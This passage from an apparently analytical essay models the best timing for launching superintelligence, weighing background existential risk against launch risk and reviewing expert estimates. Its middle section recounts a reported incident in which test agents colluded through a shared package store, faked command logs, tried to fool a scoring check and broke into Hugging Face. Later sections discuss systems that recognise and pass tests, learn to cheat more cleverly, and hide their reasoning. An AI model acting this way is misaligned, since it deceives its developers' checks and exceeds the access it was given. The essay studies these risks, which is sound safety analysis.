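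In their worked example, the hazard is 0.1% a year, technology grows by 2% a year, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, a gain that a modest increase in some other risk would cancel.

The result also depends on safety policy keeping up with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. The hazard after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If *A* grows as the square root of (1 + *t*), total risk is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*) to the power 1.5, total risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Many critics of present governments have roughly this worry, that institutions learn at a fixed pace. If they are right, the model gives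 no general reason to hurry.

A commenter on the forum page *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* doubts that wealth makes people safer at all when states fear one another. A government that fears conquest may spend on dangerous weapons however rich its people are. The objection is strong for nuclear war but weaker for accidents in civilian laboratories.

The case for speed also changes if inventing something is itself dangerous, which is called transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model this by making the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years needed for the same progress, so the total risk stays the same. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, so the total doubles. If ζ is below 1, going faster lowers the total. When all the risk comes from new inventions,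 stopping completely is safest. An ideal government makes speed safer in their model, because faster progress prompts more precautions. They acknowledge that this relies partly on precautions that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for pathogens, unlike protective equipment, which every laboratory has to have for itself.

In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, overstates this result by treating it as proof that a pause in technology only increases people's exposure to danger. The argument against stagnation concerns technology as a whole, whereas a pause on superintelligence would leave people free to develop vaccines, better sensors and cleaner energy. The launch of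 a superintelligence is also a clear example of transition risk, and speed has an ambiguous effect on that kind of risk.

### What to leave out of the estimate

Corruption, wasted money and stupid wars belong in *h* only to the extent that they make an existential catastrophe more likely. People who are angry with their governments tend to include too much. If worse diplomacy doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, it would add about 0.001% a year to *h*, on Ord's 2020 figure. Existential risk can also fall while policy is poor, as climate change shows. Governments have cut emissions more slowly than many people hoped, yet Ord thinks the existential risk from climate change has fallen. The world is no longer heading for the worst emissions scenario, and scientists have narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme outcomes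 less likely.

Counting disasters from which people would recover can inflate the figure even more. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, put the chance of a natural pandemic that kills at least about a million people at 22% over ten years, or roughly 2.5% a year. They count four such pandemics in the past hundred years, and humanity recovered from all of them. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000 per century, which is a yearly rate about 25,000 times smaller than Samotsvety's.

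The same confusion can arise with larger disasters. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) mentions an estimate of 1 in 2 for the collapse of civilisation this century. Using that as the risk of existential catastrophe would give about 0.7% a year, nearly eight times the rate from Ord's non-AI figures. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis also covers disasters short of existential catastrophe, since he counts the death of 15% of the world's population as devastation. An estimate of existential risk should include such events by multiplying the chance of the disaster by the chance that survivors never recover. If a collapse had a 50% chance of happening in a century and survivors had a 5% chance of never rebuilding, it would contribute 2.5% a century.

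It is easy to count the risk from AI twice. In a May 2026 lecture, the Australian Treasury (2026) gave Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of extinction with "no survivors, no recovery, no second act". Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse and dystopia, and more than half of it comes from misaligned AI. Using the whole 1 in 6 as the risk of waiting for superintelligence would treat the danger of AI as a reason to build it sooner, and would roughly double *h*.

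AI that people already use is harder to classify. Ord expected language models to help criminals make pathogens unless developers removed those abilities. If criminals can already download such a model, the danger will last through any delay, so it belongs in *h*. But if the danger would come from stronger models that companies release on the way to superintelligence, hurrying would bring it forward, and a pause covering those models would postpone it.

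## Estimating the risk of building, and how much waiting lowers it

Waiting a year at a 0.1% hazard is worthwhile if it makes the launch of superintelligence much safer. Whether it does depends on the transition risk, *r*, and on how fast waiting lowers it. Nobody has ever launched a superintelligence, so *r* can't be estimated by counting past cases, as astronomers do with asteroid impacts. Estimates rest mostly on the behaviour of weaker systems and the judgement of people who work on AI.

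### What the estimates count

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thought there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that he called the risk from existing models "low" but worried that AI might soon be able to improve itself.

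Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard way of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the same week. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would take off fairly gradually and that people would make it safe.

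By November Christiano sounded more worried. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) presents three lectures in which he spoke of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant a takeover in which AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought the chance of this would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way. He expects them to go more slowly than that, so this estimate doesn't replace the 15%. But Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in two months he had raised his probability of a sustained acceleration in AI research from a half to about two thirds.

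Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has given the same 10–20% estimate for two different events. In a 2024 interview described in Madhyamam's *AI could pose an existential threat*, he was estimating the chance that AI would wipe out humanity, possibly within 30 years. In Fortune's *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he was estimating the chance that AI will "take over", and he called the figure a "wild guess". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). His estimate might include disasters caused by people misusing an obedient AI.

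| Who | Event | Period or condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest path | About 50% |
| Hinton, 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
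| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from misaligned AI | A century | 10% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Human extinction | If anyone builds superintelligence | Near certainty |

Averaging made sense for the forecasting tournament, where everyone answered the same question, but the estimates in this table are for different events, so their average would not estimate the probability of any one of them.

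Most of these figures are not estimates of *r* either. Transition risk is the chance of catastrophe if a superintelligence is launched, whereas Hubinger's figure also allows for the chance that nobody launches one within ten years. For illustration, if he thought only a superintelligence could kill everyone and put the chance of a launch in that time at 50%, his 10% would imply an *r* of 20%. If he put the chance of a launch at 25%, it would imply an *r* of 40%.

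The gap is easiest to see in Christiano's case. In his September statement, he also says that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". That puts *r* above 50% for a launch with present methods. Taking his 15% as the transition risk would therefore understate his view by a factor of at least three. The 15% also includes his guess about how companies and governments will respond to the danger, so using it to argue that they needn't respond would be circular.

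An estimate that covers only extinction is a lower bound on *r*. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence would not necessarily kill everyone, and losing control permanently could be an existential catastrophe even if people survived.

Sceptics give much lower figures or none. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, calls a hostile superintelligence "very improbable" and compares worrying about it to worrying about an alien invasion. The median superforecaster put the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1%, so the median for AI alone should have been no higher. But the superforecasters underestimated how soon AI would excel at mathematics.

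Another objection, in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), is that people who quote such numbers are only reporting a gut feeling. Christiano largely agrees, saying there is no quantitative model to use and no class of similar events to count. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 10% and 15%, but it doesn't support an estimate of 1%, which would also be a gut feeling.

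Some critics say that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that suits them, Axios reports. Another worry is that people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so a survey of AI safety workers will find a lot of fear. Both points are reasons to discount the estimates somewhat, but neither explains why the head of alignment science at a company about to sell its shares announced that the company had no plan.

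For a launch in the next few years with present methods, an *r* of 1% or 2% is hard to reconcile with the lack of a plan. An *r* near 100% is also hard to justify, because it requires confidence that nothing learned on the way will help. Even a heavily discounted estimate is large compared with the background risk. Ord's non-AI figures imply a background risk of about 0.27% over three years. Christiano's 15% estimate for AI is more than 50 times as high, and a tenth of his estimate would still be more than five times as high. This difference favors waiting only if waiting lowers *r*.

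### What present systems have done

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI for the evaluation organisation METR, trying to find out why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their report, is the most detailed public account of misalignment in a real system.

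The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a known weakness, which the agent had to use to retrieve a hidden string of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. These agents discovered that they could contact one another through a shared store of software packages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the resulting message board.

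Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted these and passed. But they had read a paper about the test and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had got each flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't switched on. Some tried to replace the target software with an easier version, and others learned to fake the recorded output of their commands, which happened in about 7% of the transcripts. Some deliberately put their own tasks at risk to gather information for the rest. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

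This is misalignment in the ordinary sense, because the agents pursued a passing score in ways their developer did not want. It also shows that separate copies of an AI can cooperate to break rules without anyone telling them to. Christiano and Wiblin argue that the incident unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, and that the agents mainly lacked the ambition to take over and the view of humans as obstacles.

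Those are large omissions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a separate summary of the investigation, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to deceive a scoring program. A superintelligence that cared only about its score might still come to treat people as obstacles, since people can change the score or switch the system off. The incident makes it more believable that a superintelligence could care only about its score, but it is still a prediction that such a system would treat people as obstacles.

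The circumstances also make it risky to generalise. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model behind the attack was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A hacking test full of impossible tasks also strongly encourages cheating. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, the two most important things to know before extrapolating to superintelligence. The investigators also had to rely on AI, which was often unreliable, to read transcripts that were too long for people.

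Alignment tests can also find problems in a current system before its release, which gives the developer a reason to delay. They provide much less evidence about *r*. The tests would be useful if a superintelligence failed them, but it might pass them and be more dangerous.

The Hugging Face agents could not have taken over the world. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control, as Axios notes. The attack is evidence about what training produces, and it raises *r* for a superintelligence that developers train in the same way. It doesn't show how hard the faults are to fix, and that difficulty determines the value of waiting.

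### Whether delay postpones the solution

Agar thinks that waiting would do little to lower the risk. He separates unsolved problems that existing trends will probably solve from problems with no solution in sight. In 2015 the best electric car went 435 kilometres on a single charge. Nobody could yet build a battery for much longer trips, but engineers knew roughly how to get there by improving existing batteries. By contrast, nobody has any idea how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous. Agar thinks controlling superintelligence is like the battery problem. He expects the solution to come from progress in AI, so slowing AI would delay the solution too.

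His reason is that the ability to act in the world comes in degrees. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and could name Christchurch as a city in New Zealand, but it couldn't plan a trip there. Agar expects the first AI agents to be similarly clumsy, so if one tries to do harm, people will notice and reprogram it. Developers will correct their systems many times before any becomes competent, much as parents bring up a child. He also expects a community of AI agents to restrain any member that turns hostile.

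In response to Bostrom's 2014 book, Agar fairly points out that showing nobody could stop a hostile superintelligence does not show that a superintelligence is likely to be hostile. Later evidence supports only part of the rest of his argument. The Hugging Face agents were clumsy in his sense, since they spent days on a check that did not exist, and people caught them. But they did not restrain one another. Wijk and colleagues report that of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack.

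Correcting a model's behaviour has also turned out to be harder than Agar expected. He imagined programmers rewriting the offending lines of code, but a modern model gets its behaviour from training, so there are no such lines to rewrite. Christiano and Wiblin report that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Penalties can therefore make the problem harder to see.

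The opposing claim is that AI becomes more capable faster than people learn to make it safe. In his statement, Christiano describes how this gap could widen suddenly. Once AI can do all the work of AI research, each improvement makes it better at that research, so the next improvement comes sooner. He thinks this could begin in anywhere from several months to several years. Within six months of that point, algorithms might improve more than they have in the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Safety researchers would barely have time to understand one system before another replaced it. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano expects large parts of the development process to become extremely hard for people to follow. Safety researchers might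 therefore also have to rely on AI to check AI.

AI capabilities have improved quickly. Infobae cites Christiano's example of a benchmark of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. AI did around 40% of them acceptably by November 2026, up from less than 2% a year earlier.

Much of the disagreement is about what happens during the year of waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a year of safety research cuts the risk of any given system by 20%, while a year of ordinary AI progress makes the newest system 30% riskier. If launching today carries a 20% risk, launching the newest system a year from now will carry a 20.8% risk, so the rate of safety progress, *a*, is negative. If developers stop making systems more capable for that year, the risk falls to 16%. But if Agar is right that researchers need better AI to make progress, the same halt might lower the risk only to 19%.

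So the main question is how much safety research depends on having stronger models. Agar's argument supports building such models, but it gives no reason to release one as soon as it exists. A developer could accept everything he says about batteries and still spend a year studying a finished system before releasing it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a different reason for speed (quoted in Willison, 2026). He says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. He also says this must not become an excuse for recklessness. His argument is most persuasive if other developers carry on regardless, because there would be fewer dangerous agents to defend against if everyone slowed down together.

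### Safety work before and after the system exists

Bostrom's 2026 paper combines Agar's optimism about studying real systems with a reason to delay the launch. He divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody can build superintelligence yet. Researchers can develop theories and study weaker models, but they don't know what the final design will be, so he expects moderate progress.

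Phase 2 begins when developers have a system ready to deploy and choose to wait. Researchers can then study the system itself, run it in restricted conditions and use its abilities to help with safety work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for weeks or months (2a), then fast progress for about a year (2b). Once the easy problems are solved, he expects progress to fall back to roughly the Phase 1 rate for several years (2c) and then become very slow (2d).

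If safety work cuts the risk by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years the risk is (1 − *g*)^*t* times what it was at the start. The table starts from a 20% risk at the beginning of Phase 2. The stages are Bostrom's, but the yearly cuts and the stages' exact lengths are invented.

| Stage | Length | Yearly cut in risk | Risk at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 70% | 14.8% |
| 2b | 1 year | 40% | 8.9% |
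| 2c | 4 years | 10% | 5.8% |
| 2d | 10 years | 2% | 4.8% |

The first fifteen months remove about 11 percentage points of risk, and the next fourteen years remove only about 4. When a delay happens therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. If an extra year of work in Phase 1 cuts the risk by 10%, it would lower the risk of a launch at the end of 2b from 8.9% to 8.0%, whereas the year spent in 2b lowers it by almost 6 points. On these assumptions, someone who can get only one year of delay should save it until the system exists.

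The Hugging Face investigation gives some support to the idea of a windfall. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and learned from them that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand the scoring, not to steal answers. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked that out from theory. But in six days of study the investigators described the problem without finding a fix, and they could not run the main model themselves.

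The incident also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's model, which assumes that catastrophe can happen only at launch and so treats Phase 2 as free of risk from the system under study. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test and involved mainly a model that OpenAI never meant to release. If keeping and studying a superintelligence for fifteen months carried a 5% chance of losing control of it, that would cancel nearly half of the 11-point gain in the table. The order of work would also matter more, because researchers would have to develop good containment in Phase 1 to have it ready for Phase 2.

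### What passing a test is worth

Waiting can also help by revealing how dangerous a system is. Bostrom models this with a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing catastrophe, so a system with an 80% risk fails four times in five. In the model, developers repeat the test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%.

At the start they don't know *r*. Bostrom gives equal weight to seven possible values (1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% and 99%), so the mean is 50%. After a pass, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each value by 1 − *r*, the chance of passing if that value is correct, and rescales the weights to add up to 100%. The table shows the result if the system does not improve between tests.

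| Possible value of *r* | Weight before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | Under 0.1% |
| **Mean risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** |

One pass cuts the mean risk from 50% to about 20%, and a second cuts it to about 12%. If the first result were a failure instead, the mean would rise from 50% to 80%. Two passes nearly rule out the worst systems, but they give little evidence about whether the risk is 1% or 5%. Almost three quarters of the remaining 12% comes from the possibility that *r* is 20% or 50%.

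With such tests, the best plan is a rule for deciding when to launch based on the results, instead of a fixed launch date. In Bostrom's model, developers typically launch within a year or two unless the system started out very risky, and they wait longer if it keeps failing tests. He points out that such a rule helps only if the people in charge are willing to base the decision on the results.

The model optimistically treats each test as a harmless rehearsal of the launch. This assumption fails if the system can tell a test from the launch. The Hugging Face agents knew they were in a test, and they reasoned in detail, though incorrectly, about what the scoring program would check for. A more capable system with harmful aims could behave well until its launch.

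Suppose half of all systems can always recognise a test and pass it, whatever their true risk. One pass then lowers the mean risk only from 50% to 40%, and a second only to 39%. Further passes raise it slightly, because a perfect record is increasingly evidence that the system recognises tests. After ten passes the mean is 41%, compared with about 4% if no system could recognise tests. A failure still raises the mean to 80%, just as it would if no system could recognise them. Shelving a model that fails is therefore sensible even when the tests are poor, but releasing one because it passes is much harder to defend.

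Safety training can cause the same problem. If developers train a system on the tests it has failed, it may become safer, or it may only learn to pass them. In the second case, the failure rate falls but *r* doesn't change, so *a* appears positive when it is zero.

Evidence is more reliable when the system does not expect anyone to use it. The agents in the July incident faked records of their actions but, according to Wijk and colleagues, showed no interest in disguising their written reasoning. The investigators suspect this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning. A superintelligence might disguise its reasoning, so part of any wait would have to go into finding tests that it can't recognise. If that work cut the share of systems able to recognise a test from a half to a tenth, two passes would lower the mean risk to about 20%.

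## Finding the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of survival

McAleese's rule is that delay tends to help when the risk from AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks. On Ord's figures for the century, the two are nearly equal, at 10% for AI and about 9% for everything else, so the rule gives almost no guidance. The rule compares total risks, but people choose whether to wait another year, which removes some of the risk from AI and adds some risk from everything else.

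McAleese also makes this yearly comparison, using rough guesses from 2022. An immediate launch would carry a 50% risk, and each year of alignment research would remove about one percentage point of it. Nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters add only about 0.003% a year, so if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay the launch for a thousand years. Engineered pandemics and other new technologies add about 8% over the century, or 0.08% a year. Even with these included, a year of research removes about twelve times as much risk as the wait adds. If research removed only 0.01 percentage points a year, waiting would add more risk than it removed, even though AI would still be by far the largest danger.

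### Binder's threshold

Binder's 2021 model uses the yearly comparison to find the best launch date. In the model, people can launch a superintelligence at any time. If it is aligned, humanity achieves its full potential, and if not, humanity goes extinct. The only goal is to make the good outcome as likely as possible.

Humanity has to survive the wait and then survive the launch. With a constant background hazard *h*, the chance of surviving a wait of *t* years is exp(−*ht*). The chance that the launch then succeeds is 1 − *r*, so the overall chance of success is

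P = exp(−ht) × (1 − r)

Safety research lowers the transition risk at a constant proportional rate *a*, from *r*₀ today to

r = r₀ exp(−at)

Now consider waiting slightly longer. Research removes risk at a rate of *ar* a year. The hazard destroys chances of success at a rate of *h*(1 − *r*) a year, because a catastrophe during the wait only costs humanity a launch that would have worked. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

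ar > h(1 − r)

Collecting the terms in *r* gives *r*(*a* + *h*) > *h*. The best moment to launch is therefore when *r* has fallen to

r* = h / (a + h)

If *r* is already below the threshold *r**, launching immediately gives the best chance of survival. Otherwise, the best wait is ln(*r*₀/*r**)/*a* years. With *h* at 0.1% and *a* at 10% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%.

Waiting until the risk is that low makes sense because, until then, safety work raises the chance of survival by more than the background hazard lowers it. Early work helps much more than later work. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%. Cutting a 1% risk by a tenth raises it only from 99% to 99.1%, and a year's hazard of 0.1% cancels that gain. Bostrom summarises Binder's optimum as the point where the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background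 hazard. That is correct if "safety" means the chance of a successful launch, which improves more and more slowly, but it does not mean that *a* equals *h*.

### Thirty years or eight

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk and *a* is 10% a year. The table gives the chance of success after different waits, for hazards of 0.1% and 1% a year.

| Wait | Risk at launch | Success if *h* is 0.1% | Success if *h* is 1% |
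|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 8 years | 9.0% | 90% | 84% |
| 14 years | 4.9% | 94% | 83% |
| 20 years | 2.7% | 95% | 80% |
| 30 years | 1.0% | 96% | 73% |
| 50 years | 0.1% | 95% | 61% |

If the hazard is 0.1%, the best wait is about 30 years, which gives humanity a 96% chance of survival. If it is 1%, the best wait is about 8 years, and the chance is 84%. Waiting 30 years when the hazard is really 1% lowers the chance by 11 percentage points to 73%, which is worse than launching immediately. Waiting only 8 years when the hazard is really 0.1% lowers it by 6 points. If the two hazards seem equally likely, waiting about 14 years gives the highest average chance of survival.

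A hazard of 1% a year is higher than most published estimates of the risk of waiting, and even then launching today isn't the best choice. With a 20% starting risk, an immediate launch is best only if the yearly hazard, *h*, is at least a quarter of *a*, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Someone who accepts a hazard of 0.1% and still wants to launch today would therefore have to believe that a year of safety work removes less than 0.4% of the existing risk, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. That could be true if safety research is stuck, but a low opinion of governments isn't enough to establish it.

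People argue about whether the risk of launching now is 20% or 50%. The answer matters a lot to anyone about to launch, but little to someone who can wait. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, raising the starting risk from 20% to 50% lengthens the best wait from 30 years to 39 and lowers the chance of success by about one percentage point. The speed of safety progress, *a*, matters much more. If it were 1% a year instead of 10%, the best wait from a 20% risk would be 79 years, and humanity's chance of success would be 84%.

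Binder also derives a limit on waiting that holds however fast research goes. Even if research made the launch perfectly safe, the chance of success after *t* years could not exceed exp(−*ht*). If launching today carries a 20% risk and the annual hazard *h* is 1%, waiting longer than about 22 years is worse than launching now. At a hazard of 0.1%, the limit is about 223 years.

### How far the dates can be trusted

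These dates assume that research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk each year. McAleese instead assumes that it removes one percentage point a year, reasoning that more researchers and more relevant experiments will offset diminishing returns. The 50% risk would then be gone after 50 years, and at a hazard of 0.08% it would be worth waiting the full 50 years. If research removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the risk would start falling at the same pace, but the best wait would be about 128 years. The proportional assumption seems more plausible for the last part of the work, since reducing the risk from 2% to 1% is probably much harder than reducing it from 50% to 49%.

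There might also be a floor below which safety work can't reduce the risk. If that floor were 5%, someone who insisted on Binder's 1% would wait forever. With the other numbers from the main example unchanged, the best plan would be to launch after about 28 years, at a risk of just under 6%. So 1% is the level at which another year of waiting no longer improves humanity's chance of survival if progress is proportional, not a general safety standard.

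A stall creates the opposite problem. Suppose the risk will stay at 20% for ten years, until a new technique cuts it to 5%. In each of those years, launching immediately is better than waiting one more year, but waiting for the technique raises humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 94%. Binder acknowledges that the condition is local in this sense. A developer who expects a breakthrough has to compare whole plans, but one who merely hopes for one can use the same reasoning to wait indefinitely.

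Binder concludes that humanity should eventually launch superintelligence however dangerous it is, because the model assumes a constant hazard. Under a constant hazard, extinction is certain in the long run, so even a launch with a 99% risk is better than never launching. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that this conclusion depends on the hazard never falling towards zero. If the hazard started at 0.1% and fell by 2% a year, the total risk of extinction over all future time would be about 5%. Never launching would then give about a 95% chance of survival, far better than a launch with a 99% risk.

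Bostrom expects the hazard to rise instead. If it started at 0.1% and grew by 5% a year, the best wait in the main example would shorten from 30 years to about 20. A single dangerous invention could matter even more, and McAleese considers such inventions the best argument for speeding up. If one were due in 15 years and carried a one-off 5% risk, launching just before it would give a 94% chance of success, compared with 91% for waiting the full 30 years. If the risk were 2%, the two dates would be about equally good.

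Binder's model also assumes that success ends all other danger. If success removed only half of the yearly hazard, only that half would count against waiting, and the best wait in the main example would rise from 30 years to about 37.

Another assumption, that all surviving futures are equally good, has a larger effect. Binder makes it explicitly so that only the probability of success counts. But if a year of waiting made the expected value of a successful launch just 0.1% higher, for example because better people would control the result, that gain would cancel the loss from a 0.1% hazard. Waiting would then be worthwhile for as long as both rates lasted. If waiting instead made the outcome 0.1% worse each year, the loss from delay would double. No one can predict politics decades from now well enough to rule out such small differences, so the 30-year figure is less exact than the formula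 makes it look.

The model also gives *h* and *a* separate values, although the same institutions influence both.

### When there is no single launch

If superintelligence arrives gradually, people have to decide when to slow down as well as how long to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) replaces the single launch with an 18-month rise in capability, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. Danger accumulates with every month a model is in use and every gain in capability, and safety knowledge reduces the danger from both.

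Gan's condition for pausing resembles Binder's. If a month of research removes a fraction *m* of all later hazard, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still for that month, then a short pause helps when

mA > w

Here *w* comes from the AI people already have rather than from pandemics or nuclear war. At the start of the climb, *m* is about 0.086, *A* is 1.39 and *w* is only 0.002, so a pause is very valuable. By about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and little of the climb is left for new knowledge to make safer.

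This goes against Bostrom's advice to save most of the delay until the system exists, because Gan treats that system as the main danger even while researchers study it. But Gan's basic scenario assumes that everything researchers learn from early models stays useful, and that stronger models don't make safety research more productive. If research became three times as productive as models grew stronger, and half of the early knowledge lost its value, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to about month nine. That would lower the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 27%, compared with 75% at full speed with no pause. The benefit of waiting is small, and in a real project the developers might lose control before month nine.

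These percentages come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Gan treats this quantity as the central unknown, and it accounts for the difference between 30 years and 79 in Binder's model.

### Actors who fear for their own survival

Binder's threshold is for humanity as a whole. An invasion or a coup can destroy a government without endangering humanity, so the hazard a government cares about may be much higher than *h*. If a government believes it has a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and *a* is 10%, it will launch when the risk falls to about 9%. Humanity would do better if the government waited until the risk fell to 1%. In the main example, the government launches after 8 years, which gives humanity a 90% chance of success instead of 96%.

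Binder warns that spreading a safety technique could therefore raise total risk, by making superintelligence safe enough for a frightened government to launch but not safe enough for the launch to be in humanity's interest. The technique wouldn't necessarily have this effect. If the risk were 12% and falling by 10% a year, a government willing to launch at 9% would do so in about three years anyway. A technique that cut the risk to 8% today would bring the launch forward and make it slightly safer.

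The harm occurs when the government would otherwise have waited. Suppose its fear comes from a crisis that it expects to last, but that ends after two years. Without the technique, it is still waiting when the crisis ends, and can then wait until the risk falls to 1%, which gives humanity about a 97% chance of success. With the technique, it launches during the crisis at a risk of 8%, and humanity's chance is 92%. So the warning is a reason to be careful about timing and about who receives a technique, but only a weak reason to stop safety research.

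*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) discusses the same danger and calls it the "dangerous valley problem". *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, shows that it can arise with only one developer and no enemies. In the post's model, other people do an amount of safety work, *S*, and a lab then chooses the capability, *C*, of the AI it deploys. The chance of survival is exp(−*C*/*S*), and the lab values survival at *C* + 1, where the 1 stands for life without AI. The lab does best to deploy nothing until *S* exceeds 1, and then to set *C* to *S* − 1. Survival is certain when *S* is 1, but its probability falls to 61% when *S* is 2 and 47% when *S* is 4, because the lab responds to the extra safety work by deploying a more capable AI.

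Aeroplanes show both the problem and its limit. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anybody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was popular, further safety work made each flight much safer, since passengers gain little from a pilot who flies recklessly. In the lab's case, if capability above 3 brought no further benefit, raising *S* from 4 to 30 would increase the chance of survival from 47% to about 90%. Compensation is likely to be worst when a system is just safe enough that people want to use it and would still gain a lot by making it more powerful. Superintelligence could stay in that range for a long time, because the possible gains are so large.

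Competition gives developers another reason to launch too early. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that complete the climb in 18 months when they race, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. The common rule that best serves their joint interests extends the climb to 69 months and cuts the risk to about 4%. The labs race because going faster improves each one's chance of winning the market, and each counts only its own share of the damage from a catastrophe. Gan assumes the 18 months to set the strength of the competition, so it is not evidence that labs will race that fast. The useful result is how much the pace that suits each lab differs from the pace that suits them all.

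*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about a two-player, winner-takes-all race. Under some conditions, both players deploy early even though they expect to lose by it on average, because waiting means letting the other win. A worse catastrophe widens the range of conditions under which this happens, rather than deterring the players. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind in a two-player race pushed people towards choosing unsafe development over safe development. A game with small stakes can't establish how a government would behave, but it suggests that an actor's tolerance for risk can change during a race, even when the technology is no safer.

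## Deciding whose interests count

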